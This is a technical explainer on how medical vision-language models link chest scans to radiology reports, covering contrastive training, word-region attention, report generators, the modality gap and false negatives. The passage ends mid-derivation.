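# Misalignment between image regions and report text in medical vision-language models

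## How do medical models connect a scan to its report?

Medical vision-language models are machine-learning models that take in medical images and text, either to compare the two or to write text about the image. Researchers train most of them on hospital archives, where each scan already has a radiologist's report, so collecting the pairs takes little extra work. The pairs record which report belongs to which scan, but not which words describe which part of the image. Misalignment is a faulty connection between image and text. For example, a model may match a phrase to the wrong lung or report a finding that the scan does not show.

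Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Vision-Language Models*, reviewed 167 studies and grouped the models' applications into diagnosis, segmentation (outlining an organ or lesion), report generation and general models that handle many tasks. Most work on misalignment uses chest X-rays because large public collections of them come with reports. Some studies use chest CT.

### What a radiology report contains

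A radiologist's report has separate sections. The findings section lists the observations, and the impression sums up the clinical assessment. An invented report for one chest radiograph might read:

> *Findings:* Small right pleural effusion, unchanged since the previous radiograph. No pneumothorax. Heart size normal.
>
> *Impression:* Stable small right pleural effusion.

A pleural effusion is fluid between the lung and the chest wall, and a pneumothorax is air in the same space. The phrase "small right pleural effusion" refers to a specific place in the image, usually the bottom corner of the right lung, which appears on the viewer's left because a radiograph shows the patient as if face to face. The rest of the report is harder to match to particular regions.

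Radiologists routinely record absent diseases, as in "No pneumothorax", whereas captions of everyday photos rarely mention what is absent, as Boecking, Usuyama and colleagues (2022) point out in *Making the Most of Text Semantics to Improve Biomedical Vision–Language Processing*. Research groups differ on which image region, if any, a model should match to a negative finding. The annotation rules in *MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) require no box for one, while *Does Vision-Language Pretraining Granularity Matter?* (Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra, 2026) assigns each to the region where the disease would normally appear. Correct alignment therefore depends partly on convention, and scores from datasets with different conventions do not measure quite the same thing.

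The word "unchanged" causes another difficulty because no single image can show it. *PaliGemma 2* (2024), which presents a family of general-purpose vision-language models, describes using a language model to delete mentions of earlier X-rays from the training reports, because the model being trained was not given those images. Bannur and colleagues instead gave their model the previous scan and its report as extra input.

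### Dual encoders and the contrastive loss

One basic design is the dual encoder, in which an image encoder and a text encoder output vectors of the same length, called embeddings, that can be compared directly. *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early medical version, ConVIRT, and the general model CLIP later used a simplified form of it. ConVIRT passes the scan through a convolutional network and one randomly chosen sentence of the report through a language model, then projects both outputs into a shared space. Contrastive training raises the similarity of true image-report pairs and lowers that of mismatched pairs.

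Each training step uses a batch of N pairs. For the scan with embedding $v_i$ and its own text with embedding $u_i$, the loss is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\langle v_i, u_i\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle v_i, u_k\rangle/\tau)}$$

The angle brackets stand for cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1, and the temperature τ is a small positive number that magnifies differences between similarities. This is the InfoNCE loss, which Zhang and colleagues explain as the loss of an N-way classifier that tries to pick a scan's true report from the N reports in the batch. A second loss matches reports to scans, and the training objective is a weighted average of both.

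Suppose a batch holds three patients, with these invented similarities:

| | Report A: small right effusion | Report B: normal chest | Report C: enlarged heart, small right effusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Scan B | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Scan C | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.55 |

With τ = 0.1, the exponentials in the first row are about 403, 20 and 148. Report A's share of the total is 403/572, or 0.71, and the loss for scan A is −ln 0.71, or about 0.35. The losses for scans B and C are 0.01 and 0.33, so the average is 0.23. The average in the report-to-scan direction is 0.24. If training raises the similarity of scan A and report A from 0.60 to 0.70 without changing the other similarities, the loss for scan A drops to 0.14.

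The same step also pushes scan A away from the other two reports in proportion to their shares of the total, which are 0.26 for report C and 0.04 for report B. The push is therefore stronger for report C, which also describes a small right effusion. The loss treats report C as a mismatch only because it came from another patient.

All of this is global alignment, the agreement between a whole image and a whole report. The loss doesn't refer to positions in the image, and Musinguzi and colleagues note that global objectives do not explicitly model the relation between image regions and text. For example, BioViL, the model of Boecking and colleagues, computes the image embedding by averaging the vectors of a grid of image patches. Shuffling these vectors among the grid positions changes neither the average nor the loss. A high similarity between scan A and its report may therefore come from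 the corner of the right lung, or from some other part of the image that tends to occur with effusions.

Doctors drain a pneumothorax through a chest tube, so tubes and reports of pneumothorax tend to occur together. Boecking and colleagues warn that a model can reach high classification accuracy by detecting the tube. Its loss would be just as low as that of a model that detected the air around the lung.

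### From words to regions

Local alignment is the agreement between a phrase and the image region it describes. Researchers usually inspect it with a similarity map, a heatmap that shows how strongly each region matches a text. BioViL produces one without any local training. Its text encoder turns a phrase into a vector, its image encoder produces one vector per patch, and the cosine similarity between the phrase vector and each patch vector gives a grid of values between −1 and 1. If the phrase describes an effusion, the bright cells should cover the effusion when the map is laid over the radiograph. Finding the region for a phrase this way is called phrase grounding.

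Huang, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *GLoRIA*, built the link between words and regions into the training itself. Their image encoder outputs a vector $v_j$ for each of M regions, and their text encoder a vector $t_i$ for each of W words. (The tokeniser splits a term like "cardiomegaly" into fragments, so GLoRIA averages the fragments to get one vector per word.) For each word, the model computes a weight for every region:

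$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(t_i \cdot v_j/\tau_2)}{\sum_{k=1}^{M}\exp(t_i \cdot v_k/\tau_2)}, \qquad c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{M} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The weights $a_{ij}$ are the word's attention over the image, and they add up to one. The vector $c_i$ summarizes the image for that word. For example, an image might have only four regions, whose dot products with "effusion" are 0.6 for the lower right lung, 0.2 for the lower left and 0.1 for each of the upper two. With τ₂ = 0.2, the lower right lung gets 77% of the weight, the lower left 10% and the upper regions 6% each. *That's the Wrong Lung!* (McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues, 2022) makes a map for a whole sentence by averaging the weights over its words and then interpolating them to the size of the image.

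GLoRIA next combines the words into a single matching score for scan and report,

$$Z = \tau_3 \log \sum_{i=1}^{W} \exp(\langle c_i, t_i\rangle/\tau_3)$$

and puts Z in the place of the cosine similarity in an InfoNCE loss, again in both directions. This local loss is added on top of the global one. Its benefit lies mainly with small lesions. An effusion that fills 2% of the image makes up roughly 2% of an averaged image vector, and everything else in the chest can drown it out. Under the local loss, the word "effusion" can draw most of its summary vector from those few regions.

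However, the local loss contains no boxes, so the only supervision is still which report came with which scan. A high Z requires some region to resemble the word, but a radiologist might mark a different region. The weights also have to add up to one, even for words like "no" and "unchanged", so the model must always attend to some part of the image, although many report sentences refer to no particular place. The smaller τ₃ is, the more Z depends on the best-matching words alone, so a report can match well on "effusion" while "right" hardly counts. These limitations may help explain why McInerney and colleagues found that GLoRIA's maps often looked plausible at first sight but were barely responsive to the words.

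### Report generators

A report generator is a vision-language model that writes the report itself. Srivastava, Bhosale and colleagues (2026), in *CWCD*, set out the common construction. An image encoder turns the scan into a sequence of feature vectors. A small network, the adapter, converts each of them to the format in which a language model receives words, and the results are image tokens. The language model takes the image tokens v first, then the written instructions u, and produces the report r one token at a time:

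$$P(r \mid v, u) = \prod_{t} P(r_t \mid v, u, r_{<t})$$

MAIRA-2, by Bannur and colleagues, cuts an image of 518 × 518 pixels into squares of 14 × 14, which makes 37 × 37 = 1,369 image tokens. Its image encoder has 87 million parameters and stays frozen. Training changes only the adapter, a four-layer network, and the language model, which has 7 billion parameters. A more recent system, UniRG-CXR, described by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, starts from a general vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. After ordinary training on reports, it goes through reinforcement learning, which rewards reports that score well on a mixture of quality measures. It set a new overall record on ReXrank, a public leaderboard for chest X-ray reports.

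In this formula, each new token depends on both the image and $r_{<t}$, the text written so far. When the earlier words are enough to predict the next one, the model can do well in training without using the image. Srivastava and colleagues looked for signs of this in LLaVA-Rad, another radiology report generator, on 100 scans. As the report grew longer, attention shifted from the image tokens to the text. They suspect this shift leads the model to add findings that often accompany those it has already mentioned. For example, after "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart) it tends to add pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs), since the two often occur together in heart failure. This explanation is reasonable but still a hypothesis, because attention weights are only indirect evidence of what a model uses.

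Researchers judge generated reports by their findings as well as their wording. CheXbert, an automatic labeller, converts a report into yes-or-no entries for 14 observations, such as pleural effusion and pneumothorax. Clinical F1 measures the overlap between the entries for the generated report and those for the radiologist's report. If P is the share of generated findings that also appear in the radiologist's report, and R is the share of the radiologist's findings that the model reproduced, then F1 = 2PR/(P + R). Micro-F1 pools the entries for all observations before this calculation. Macro-F1 averages the separate scores for each observation, so a rare finding counts as much as a common one. Some studies use only five observations: cardiomegaly, edema, consolidation, atelectasis (partial lung collapse) and pleural effusion.

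Scores leave plenty of room for improvement. In *Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision–Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compare 16 systems. Their model, CheXLoc, had the best micro-F1, at 0.534 over 14 observations, with a precision of 0.571 and a recall of 0.502. The measure is also weak for judging alignment because its labels carry no location. If the reference report has "small right pleural effusion", a generated report with "small left pleural effusion" is scored as fully correct.

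### The data

A handful of datasets supply most of the evidence.

- MIMIC-CXR holds about 377,000 chest radiographs from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They belong to 227,835 imaging studies of 65,379 patients, each with its free-text report.
- CheXpert is a collection of similar size from Stanford. Its first release had no reports, and Huang and colleagues had to request them from its creators to train GLoRIA on 191,229 frontal images. A later release, CheXpert Plus, includes them. (CheXpert is also the name of an older rule-based labeller, not to be confused with CheXbert.)
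- Chest ImaGenome adds boxes to MIMIC-CXR and links them to report sentences. The boxes mark anatomical regions such as the left lung, so they are usually much larger than the finding itself. Software produced the annotations, and people then corrected them for 1,000 image-report pairs.
- MS-CXR has 1,153 pairs of a phrase and its boxes, covering eight findings in roughly equal numbers. Two board-certified radiologists annotated and verified them. These boxes mark the findings.
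- ROCO contains roughly 80,000 radiology figures from biomedical articles. Its texts are figure captions, which are shorter than reports and serve another purpose.
- CT-RATE pairs about 25,000 chest CT volumes with their reports.

The images in MS-CXR and Chest ImaGenome come from MIMIC-CXR, which is also the most common training set. Good localisation on these datasets is therefore mostly evidence of how well a model performs on images from one Boston hospital.

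### Four failures with one name

Researchers speak of misalignment for at least four different failures, and a model can have one of them without the others.

In a dual encoder, image and text embeddings may form separate clouds in the shared space, with a modality gap between them. This gap need not affect the matching. If it lowered every similarity in the table above by 0.3, scan A would have similarities of 0.30, 0.00 and 0.20. The loss would stay the same, because a constant cancels out of the fraction, and the ranking of the reports would not change.

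Matching a scan to the wrong report is a separate error from linking a phrase to the wrong region. If scan A came out closest to report C, the match would be wrong, since patient A has a normal heart. But the phrase "small right pleural effusion" from report C would still fit scan A, and a similarity map for it could still highlight the correct corner. In the chest tube example, the report is right but the region is wrong. *PLRS-IC* (2026), a proposal for chest X-ray alignment, makes much the same distinction. It attributes local ambiguity to the image, where one finding can look different across projections, and global ambiguity to the contrastive training on whole reports.

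A model can also match a correct sentence to the wrong region, which could mislead a doctor reading the report. MAIRA-2 can write a box after each sentence, and Bannur and colleagues scored the text and boxes separately. They counted a sentence's boxes as correct if at least half of their area fell inside the reference boxes. When the text of a sentence with boxes was correct, its boxes were also correct 69% of the time on one test set and 80% on another.

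The last failure is that report generators can write text without using the image. In the CheXLoc study, Liu and colleagues replaced the radiograph with a blank image and measured how far a composite quality score fell. CheXLoc lost 0.434 points, and the other models lost between 0.019 and 0.235. The comparison somewhat favors CheXLoc, because a model that writes better reports to begin with has more to lose, but a drop of 0.019 means that the scan contributed almost nothing to the score. Models can also take text from an earlier report. When the UniRG-CXR team, Liu and colleagues at Microsoft Research, gave several models the patient's previous report, GPT-5 and MedGemma scored barely higher than a baseline that copied it. A copied sentence about an effusion would still be correct if the effusion had not changed, and "No pneumothorax" is true of most patients whether or not the model used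 their scans.

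## Why do image and report embeddings sit apart, and does it matter?

In most dual encoders, image embeddings and text embeddings form separate clusters with a modality gap between them. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named the gap in *Mind the Gap* and found it in models of photos, videos, amino-acid sequences and medical images. Their medical example was ConVIRT. Researchers still disagree about what causes the gap and whether to remove it.

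### Measuring the gap and the clusters

Dual encoders normally scale every embedding to length 1, so all embeddings lie on a sphere. Let $v_i$ be the embedding of a scan and $t_i$ that of its report. If $\mu_v$ is the average of all the scan embeddings in a dataset and $\mu_t$ the average of all the report embeddings, the centroid difference is

$$\Delta = \mu_v - \mu_t$$

Its length ‖Δ‖ is the usual measure of the gap. It is 0 when the two means coincide and can't exceed 2.

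The mean resultant length R measures how tightly a cluster is packed. It is the length of the cluster's mean, $R_v = \lVert\mu_v\rVert$ for scans and $R_t = \lVert\mu_t\rVert$ for reports. R ranges from near 0, when the embeddings point in all directions and cancel out, to 1, when they all point the same way. In a large dataset, R² is almost exactly the average cosine similarity between two randomly chosen members of the cluster, so an R of 0.97 for scans means that two random scans have an average similarity of 0.94.

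The two measures are connected:

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 = R_v^2 + R_t^2 - 2\,\mu_v\cdot\mu_t$$

The product $\mu_v\cdot\mu_t$ is the average similarity between every scan and every report. If that average stays the same, tighter clusters produce a larger gap. Dividing the gap by the clusters' spread corrects for this, but Gambetti, Soares and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Alignment*, found this relative gap to be a weak predictor of retrieval on medical data.

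### How the gap arises

Neural networks tend to map all their inputs into a narrow range of directions, which Liang and colleagues call the cone effect. They took 5,000 embeddings from each of three trained encoders and found that the average similarity between embeddings from the same encoder ranged from 0.47 to 0.56, with every pair above zero. In an untrained image encoder with random weights, the average was 0.99. Random noise as input also produced a cone, so the data alone can't explain the effect.

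Much of the effect comes from activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When two vectors at right angles, with a similarity of 0, pass through a wide layer with random weights followed by ReLU, their expected similarity rises to 1/π, or about 0.32, because the outputs have no negative entries and their products can no longer cancel. A second such layer raises it to 0.49 and a third to 0.60. Liang and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, each layer of this kind very probably increases the similarity.

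The direction of the cone depends on the starting weights. When Liang and colleagues initialised one network 25 times and gave it the same data, they got 25 distinct cones. The image and text encoders in a dual encoder have different starting weights, so their embeddings begin in different cones. In an untrained CLIP model, the gap between the image and text embeddings was 1.19.

Contrastive training does not necessarily bring the cones together, since a constant added to every similarity cancels out of the loss. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) shows how this plays out under gradient descent. The loss pulls each text toward its own image and pushes it away from all images in the batch, in proportion to their shares in the softmax. If images and texts start as two tight clusters, training first shrinks the variation along the line connecting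 them. All images then have nearly the same coordinate *a* on this line, and all texts nearly the same coordinate *b*. Along the line, the pull on a text is *a* − *b*, and the push is *a* − *b* times the sum of the shares. Late in training that sum is close to 1, so the pull and push nearly cancel. Training keeps improving the match in all other directions but leaves the gap in place.

The gap also depends on temperature. With CLIP's learned temperature of 0.01, Liang and colleagues found that the loss was lowest at the model's existing gap of 0.82, and that moving the image and text clusters closer together increased it. This increase in loss gradually disappeared at higher temperatures, and fine-tuning at a temperature of 0.1 or 1 greatly reduced or closed the gap. They reproduced the increase in a simulation of six image-text pairs, but only when two images lay closer to each other's texts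 than to their own. Captions that are hard to tell apart can cause such mismatches, which are probably common in radiology archives, where thousands of reports describe the same few findings in similar words.

To separate the two influences, Liang and colleagues trained CLIP from scratch twice. With ordinary starting weights, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. The second time, they first rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, which reduced the starting gap to 0.04, but training widened it to 0.75. The loss can therefore create a gap even when the cones start almost together, though a smaller one.

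Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, dispute that cones cause the gap. They prove that the gap would be zero at the lowest possible loss, even with each modality confined to a cone. They instead blame dimension collapse, in which images and texts occupy different subspaces and the angle between these subspaces sets a minimum for the gap. Chowers and colleagues, however, obtained a gap in small simulations without any collapse. The two results are compatible, because Yi and colleagues' proof applies at the lowest possible loss, while Chowers and colleagues describe the path that gradient descent takes. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a gap remained in an idealised simulation without the previously proposed causes, and suggests the name "contrastive gap".

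### How tightly medical embeddings cluster

Restrepo, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings*, measured R for four dual encoders. CLIP and SigLIP are general models, while BioMedCLIP and MedSigLIP had medical training. The four medical datasets were MIMIC-CXR, HAM10000 (skin lesions), and BRSET and mBRSET (photographs of the retina). The other four contain everyday material: COCO-QA and DAQUAR pair photos with questions, Recipes5k pairs food photos with ingredients, and Fakeddit holds true and fake news posts. The values for MIMIC-CXR and COCO-QA were:

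| | CLIP | SigLIP | BioMedCLIP | MedSigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, MIMIC-CXR | 0.970 | 0.974 | 0.910 | 0.735 |
| Images, COCO-QA | 0.691 | 0.702 | 0.739 | 0.638 |
| Texts, MIMIC-CXR | 0.915 | 0.862 | 0.899 | 0.726 |
| Texts, COCO-QA | 0.852 | 0.743 | 0.769 | 0.751 |

In CLIP, the embeddings of two random chest radiographs have an average similarity of about 0.94, compared with 0.48 for two random photos from COCO-QA. The differences between patients must therefore be encoded in small differences between embeddings. Restrepo and colleagues attribute this high similarity to the uniformity of medical data, since all chest radiographs show the same anatomy from nearly the same angle.

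The spread of the embeddings also depends on the encoder. With MedSigLIP, the radiographs have an R of 0.735, within its range for the four everyday datasets (0.597 to 0.790), and the reports are more spread out than the COCO-QA texts. A model trained on medical images can evidently separate scans that a general model embeds almost identically. The other three medical datasets provide little evidence about reports, because their texts are patient details and other metadata.

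### Training that closes the gap

Grassucci, Cicchetti and Comminiello (2026) argue in *Closing the Gap in Multimodal Medical Representation Alignment* that medical models should close the gap between image and text embeddings. They trained dual encoders on 65,420 images from ROCO, a collection of figures from biomedical articles, and tested them on another 8,176. After ordinary contrastive training, an image and its caption had an average cosine similarity of only 0.20, an angle of almost 80 degrees.

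Their method adds two terms to the contrastive loss. For a batch of B pairs, the Align True Pairs loss is the average squared distance between partners:

$$\mathcal{L}_{ATP} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert v_i - t_i\rVert^2$$

On its own, this loss would be lowest if all images and texts collapsed into a single point. The Centroid Uniformity loss prevents that by pushing the midpoints of different pairs apart:

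$$\mathcal{L}_{CU} = \log\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{j\neq i}\exp\left(-2\lVert c_i - c_j\rVert^2\right)\right), \qquad c_i = \frac{v_i + t_i}{2}$$

Because it acts on midpoints, it can spread the pairs over the sphere without separating an image from its caption. Grassucci and colleagues compared the method with ordinary training, in which the model learns the temperature, and with training at a fixed temperature of 0.07. Recall at 10 (R@10) is the percentage of queries whose true partner ranks in the top ten.

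| Training | Similarity of true pairs | Gap | R@1 | R@5 | R@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned temperature | 0.20 | 0.40 | 39.5 | 67.4 | 74.4 |
| Fixed temperature | 0.39 | 0.14 | 38.3 | 65.8 | 75.8 |
| With both added losses | 0.54 | 0.12 | 38.9 | 68.8 | 81.8 |

The change in the gap is unlikely to explain the substantial 7.4-point gain in R@10. Fixing the temperature removed most of the gap but raised R@10 by only 1.4 points, while R@1 and R@5 fell. The added losses then raised R@10 by another 6 points. They barely changed the gap, but they did change the similarity of true pairs. R@1 remained slightly lower than with ordinary training.

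The gap accounts for only a tenth of the average squared distance between an image and its report here. That distance is ‖Δ‖² plus the variance of the individual differences $v_i - t_i$. For embeddings of length 1, an average similarity of 0.20 means an average squared distance of 2 − 2 × 0.20 = 1.60, of which the gap contributes 0.40² = 0.16. Moving the two means together would leave the other nine tenths, which comes from differences that vary from pair to pair. It also wouldn't give scans and reports more in common. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment* that the directions scans and reports share hold only 2–3.5% of the variance in chest radiograph features.

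Grassucci and colleagues also trained a decoder to write captions from the embeddings, but the scores hardly support their claim of considerable improvement. BLEU-4, which counts matching four-word sequences, rose from 3.56 to 3.64. CIDEr, which gives more weight to distinctive phrases, fell from 25.24 to 25.22.

### Close it or tune it?

The best argument for closing the gap comes from searching a database that holds both images and texts. There, the gap can make every image more similar to any other image than to its own description. Role, Meyer and Amblard (2025), in *Fill the Gap*, found this with SigLIP on everyday photos and captions, where the top result was always of the same kind as the query. They then used a spectral method to compute new coordinates for all items from the image-text similarities alone. With 60 coordinates per item, image queries returned images and texts equally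 often, and text queries returned texts 2.5 times as often as images. A hospital archive that stores scans and reports in one index could have the same problem.

Chowers and colleagues also tested robustness by moving the text embeddings toward the images, along a direction in which the texts do not differ from each other. Accuracy stayed the same, but the models changed their answers less often when noise or coarse rounding altered the embeddings. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla and colleagues (2026) split embeddings into many sparse features and found that features specific to one modality account for the whole gap. Removing these features closed the gap without harming performance. Dhimoïla and colleagues note that shifting the means gave better recall than their method but did not merge the two distributions.

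On the other side are researchers who treat the gap as a setting to adjust for each task. Liang and colleagues raised CLIP's accuracy on satellite images from 54.1% to 56.5% by narrowing the gap, and on a set of small photos from 90.1% to 90.8% by widening it. Restrepo and colleagues take the same position for medical models. They leave the encoders unchanged and shift the embeddings afterward:

$$v' = \frac{v - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta}{\lVert v - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta\rVert}, \qquad t' = \frac{t + \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta}{\lVert t + \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta\rVert}$$

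The embeddings stay the same at λ = 0, and the image and text means coincide at λ = 1, apart from the effect of scaling the vectors back to length 1. For each of eleven values of λ, Restrepo and colleagues joined the shifted image and text embeddings end to end and trained a linear classifier on the result, repeating this with five random seeds. They measured the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

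Moderate values of λ improved the AUC across the datasets, and the general models gained more on medical data than the medical models did. The AUC dipped slightly in some cases near λ = 1, mainly for the medical models on the two retina datasets. Restrepo and colleagues conclude that the best gap depends on the task, and suggest that fully closing it removes information specific to one modality. They present the AUC only as curves, so the size of these effects is hard to judge.

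### What a shift can change

The effect of a shift depends on what it moves. Suppose a scan with embedding *q* is the query and the candidates are reports with embeddings $t_j$. Adding a vector *c* to every report gives

$$q\cdot(t_j + c) = q\cdot t_j + q\cdot c$$

The last term is the same for every report, so the ranking does not change. Adding *c* to the scan gives $q\cdot t_j + c\cdot t_j$, where the last term differs between reports and can change the ranking.

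For example, suppose embeddings have three coordinates, and the first is the direction of the gap. The scan is (0.6, 0.8, 0), report A is (0, 0.6, 0.8) and report B is (−0.6, 0.8, 0). All three have length 1, and the scan and report B differ only in the gap coordinate.

| Operation | Score of report A | Score of report B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Add (0.6, 0, 0) to both reports | 0.84 | 0.64 |
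| Add it, then rescale the reports to length 1 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Subtract (0.6, 0, 0) from the scan only | 0.48 | 0.64 |

Shifting the reports raises both scores by 0.36, so report A still ranks first. Rescaling then moves report B into first place, because the shift had reduced its length to 0.8 and increased report A's to 1.17. Shifting only the scan also ranks report B first. The change in ranking helps in this example, but with other numbers it could just as easily lower the correct report's rank.

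Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, measured these differences in CLIP and SigLIP on general image datasets. In classification, where the image is the query and the class names are the candidates, subtracting a fixed offset from the image embeddings changed 27% of the predictions and lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 58.7%. In retrieval, deleting the gap direction and rescaling reduced average recall from 0.85 to 0.71, and correcting for the rescaling recovered almost all of the loss. Subtracting each modality's full mean instead raised accuracy by 2.5 points and lowered recall by only 0.014. Two methods that both "close the gap" can therefore have opposite effects on accuracy. *TowerBridge* (2026) edits a model's weights to bridge the gap, but the gap's size stayed nearly constant in all 18 models tested, while the spread of the candidates' scores fell.

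The results of Restrepo and colleagues need a separate explanation, because their classifier never compares an image with a text. It computes a score $w\cdot v + u\cdot t + b$, where *w* and *u* are learned weights and *b* is a learned constant, the bias. With $d = \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$ and no rescaling, the score after the shift is

$$w\cdot(v - d) + u\cdot(t + d) + b = w\cdot v + u\cdot t + \left[b + (u - w)\cdot d\right]$$

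The bracketed term is just another bias, so the shift doesn't let the classifier express anything new. The distance between the clusters is also irrelevant to the classifier. For example, multiplying every text embedding by −1 would change the gap drastically, but the classifier could compensate by reversing the sign of *u*.

That leaves rescaling and optimisation as possible sources of the gains. Rescaling divides each embedding by its own length, which a linear classifier can't reproduce. It also stretches the data. If the average similarity between scans and reports were 0.2, CLIP's scans from MIMIC-CXR would have a typical length of 0.78 after a full shift, and rescaling would enlarge the differences between them by a factor of about 1.3. For the photos in COCO-QA the factor would be 1.04. Larger differences speed up gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, and Restrepo and colleagues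 used a small rate and stopped training once the validation loss no longer improved. Their classifiers may therefore have made more progress on the stretched data before training stopped. This would fit their observation that the shift affects medical datasets more strongly. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026) summarises earlier work consistent with this, in which closing the gap helped retrieval but the accuracy of linear classifiers depended more on how evenly the embeddings were spread.

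The dips near λ = 1 are also unlikely to come from lost information. Shifting and rescaling an embedding keeps its direction from a point inside the sphere, at distance ‖d‖ from the centre. Each ray from that point meets the sphere exactly once, so the original embedding can always be recovered from the new one. The shift can only change how easily a linear classifier can use the information. Training the classifier to convergence, with and without rescaling, would show how much of the gain remains.

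Another weakness of the chest X-ray task is that its labels come from the same reports the classifier receives as input. Shahid and Iqbal (2026), in *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*, tested this arrangement on another chest X-ray collection with the same five findings. Report text alone reached an AUC of 0.979, compared with 0.643 for a single image. Their encoders were different, but the scan is likely to add little when the input already includes the source of the labels, and a higher AUC may only mean that the classifier extracts more from the report.

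The same algebra limits how a shift can affect the link between phrases and image regions. In a similarity map, the phrase is the query and the image patches are the candidates. Adding one vector to all patches brightens or darkens the whole map evenly, so the peak stays in place. Adding a vector to the phrase changes some patches more than others, but by the same amounts for every phrase. Before rescaling, the difference between the maps for "left effusion" and "right effusion" therefore stays the same, however far the shift closes the gap.

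## Why do scans and reports share so little signal?

Radiologists write about things the current image can't show and leave out much of what it does show. Many of their other sentences are true of most patients, so they barely help match a report to its scan. Moving image and text embeddings closer together does not increase the information that a scan and its report share.

### What radiologists add and leave out

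Radiologists often compare a scan with an earlier one, but estimates of how often depend on the counting method. In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (2022), a search of MIMIC-CXR found at least one of 18 keywords, such as "unchanged" and "prior", in 76.3% of reports. This figure is probably too high, because "change" has other uses, as in "degenerative changes". Bannur and colleagues used a language model to look for comparisons and found a similar rate, 75%. *Learning to Exploit Temporal Structure for Biomedical Vision-Language Processing* (2023) gives about 40%, but counts only reports labeled with the progression of at least one finding from a fixed list. In *STRIVE* (2026), which covers patients with two visits, the share is 55.0% for the training reports and 67.5% for the test reports. About two thirds of the comparisons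 in the test reports describe a finding as stable.

A model that receives only the current scan can learn nothing from a report's comparisons with earlier scans except how often radiologists write them. When Bannur and colleagues trained a version of MAIRA-2 without information about earlier scans, it still made such comparisons in close to 75% of its reports.

The reason for the scan also affects what the report includes. Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, note that radiologists may leave cardiomegaly out of an intensive-care report when the scan was ordered to check the position of a device. Report generators trained on such reports learn to leave it out too.

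Radiologists also differ in how much they write about normal anatomy. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) contrasts an exhaustive report with a minimal one for the same patient. Only the exhaustive report records that the lung volumes and pulmonary vessels are normal and that there is no nodule. The method in *SemEnrich* (2026) adds missing normal findings to reports, and "normal heart size" and "no pneumothorax" are among its most frequent additions. Style also varies between hospitals. In *Exploring the Capabilities of Large Language Model Encoders for Image-Text Retrieval* (2025), Ko, Yang and colleagues used reports from Seoul National University Hospital that contain only an impression, often in abbreviated notes. They found that adding such reports to the training data can make retrieval worse unless the text encoder handles different styles well.

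Even when a report and a scan cover the same finding, they may not agree. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) compares the reports of 1,000 chest X-ray studies with a separate expert review of the images. The two disagreed on whether anything was abnormal in 43% of studies. In 239 studies the report was normal but the image reviewers marked an abnormality, and in 194 the reverse was true. Most of the selected studies had abnormal reports, so the rate in routine practice may differ. Two radiologists who reviewed some of these cases attributed disagreements to causes such as borderline findings, and only rarely to plain errors. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports similar disagreement for 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, where two radiologists each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels.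 Some of that disagreement could come from the automatic labeller that extracted the labels from the reports.

### False negatives in contrastive training

Chest scans look much alike. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Medical Visual Representation Learning with Pathological-level Cross-Modal Alignment and Correlation Exploration* that a medical report usually has more than four sentences, compared with one or two for an ordinary photo caption, and that reports of different patients are often highly similar. Contrastive training nevertheless pushes each scan away from every report but its own. This can create false negatives, which are pairs that the loss treats as mismatches although the text is true of the image.

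*Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (Gao, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a batch of ten patients. Eight have a normal heart, each reported in different words, and two have cardiomegaly. The loss treats 90 image-report combinations as mismatches, but in 58 of them (8 × 7 + 2 × 1) the report is true of the scan.

Suppose a model must match ten scans to their reports, eight with normal hearts and two with cardiomegaly. It recognises heart size perfectly but uses no other information. For a scan with a normal heart, it gives each of the eight normal reports a probability of 1/8, so the loss is ln 8, or 2.08. For a scan with cardiomegaly, the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. The average loss is 1.80, compared with ln 10, or 2.30, for random guessing. The model can get below 1.80 only by learning to tell apart reports that mean the same thing,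 such as "Heart size normal" and "No cardiomegaly". It could do so by linking quirks of wording to irrelevant details of the image, such as a marker at the edge.

For scan *i*, let $p_i$ be the probabilities that the model assigns to the texts in the batch. The usual target $e_i$ puts all the probability on the scan's own text, whereas a fairer target $q_i$ would divide it equally among the $m_i$ texts that are true of the scan. Gao and colleagues split the direction in which training pushes the similarities into two parts:

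$$e_i - p_i = (q_i - p_i) + (e_i - q_i)$$

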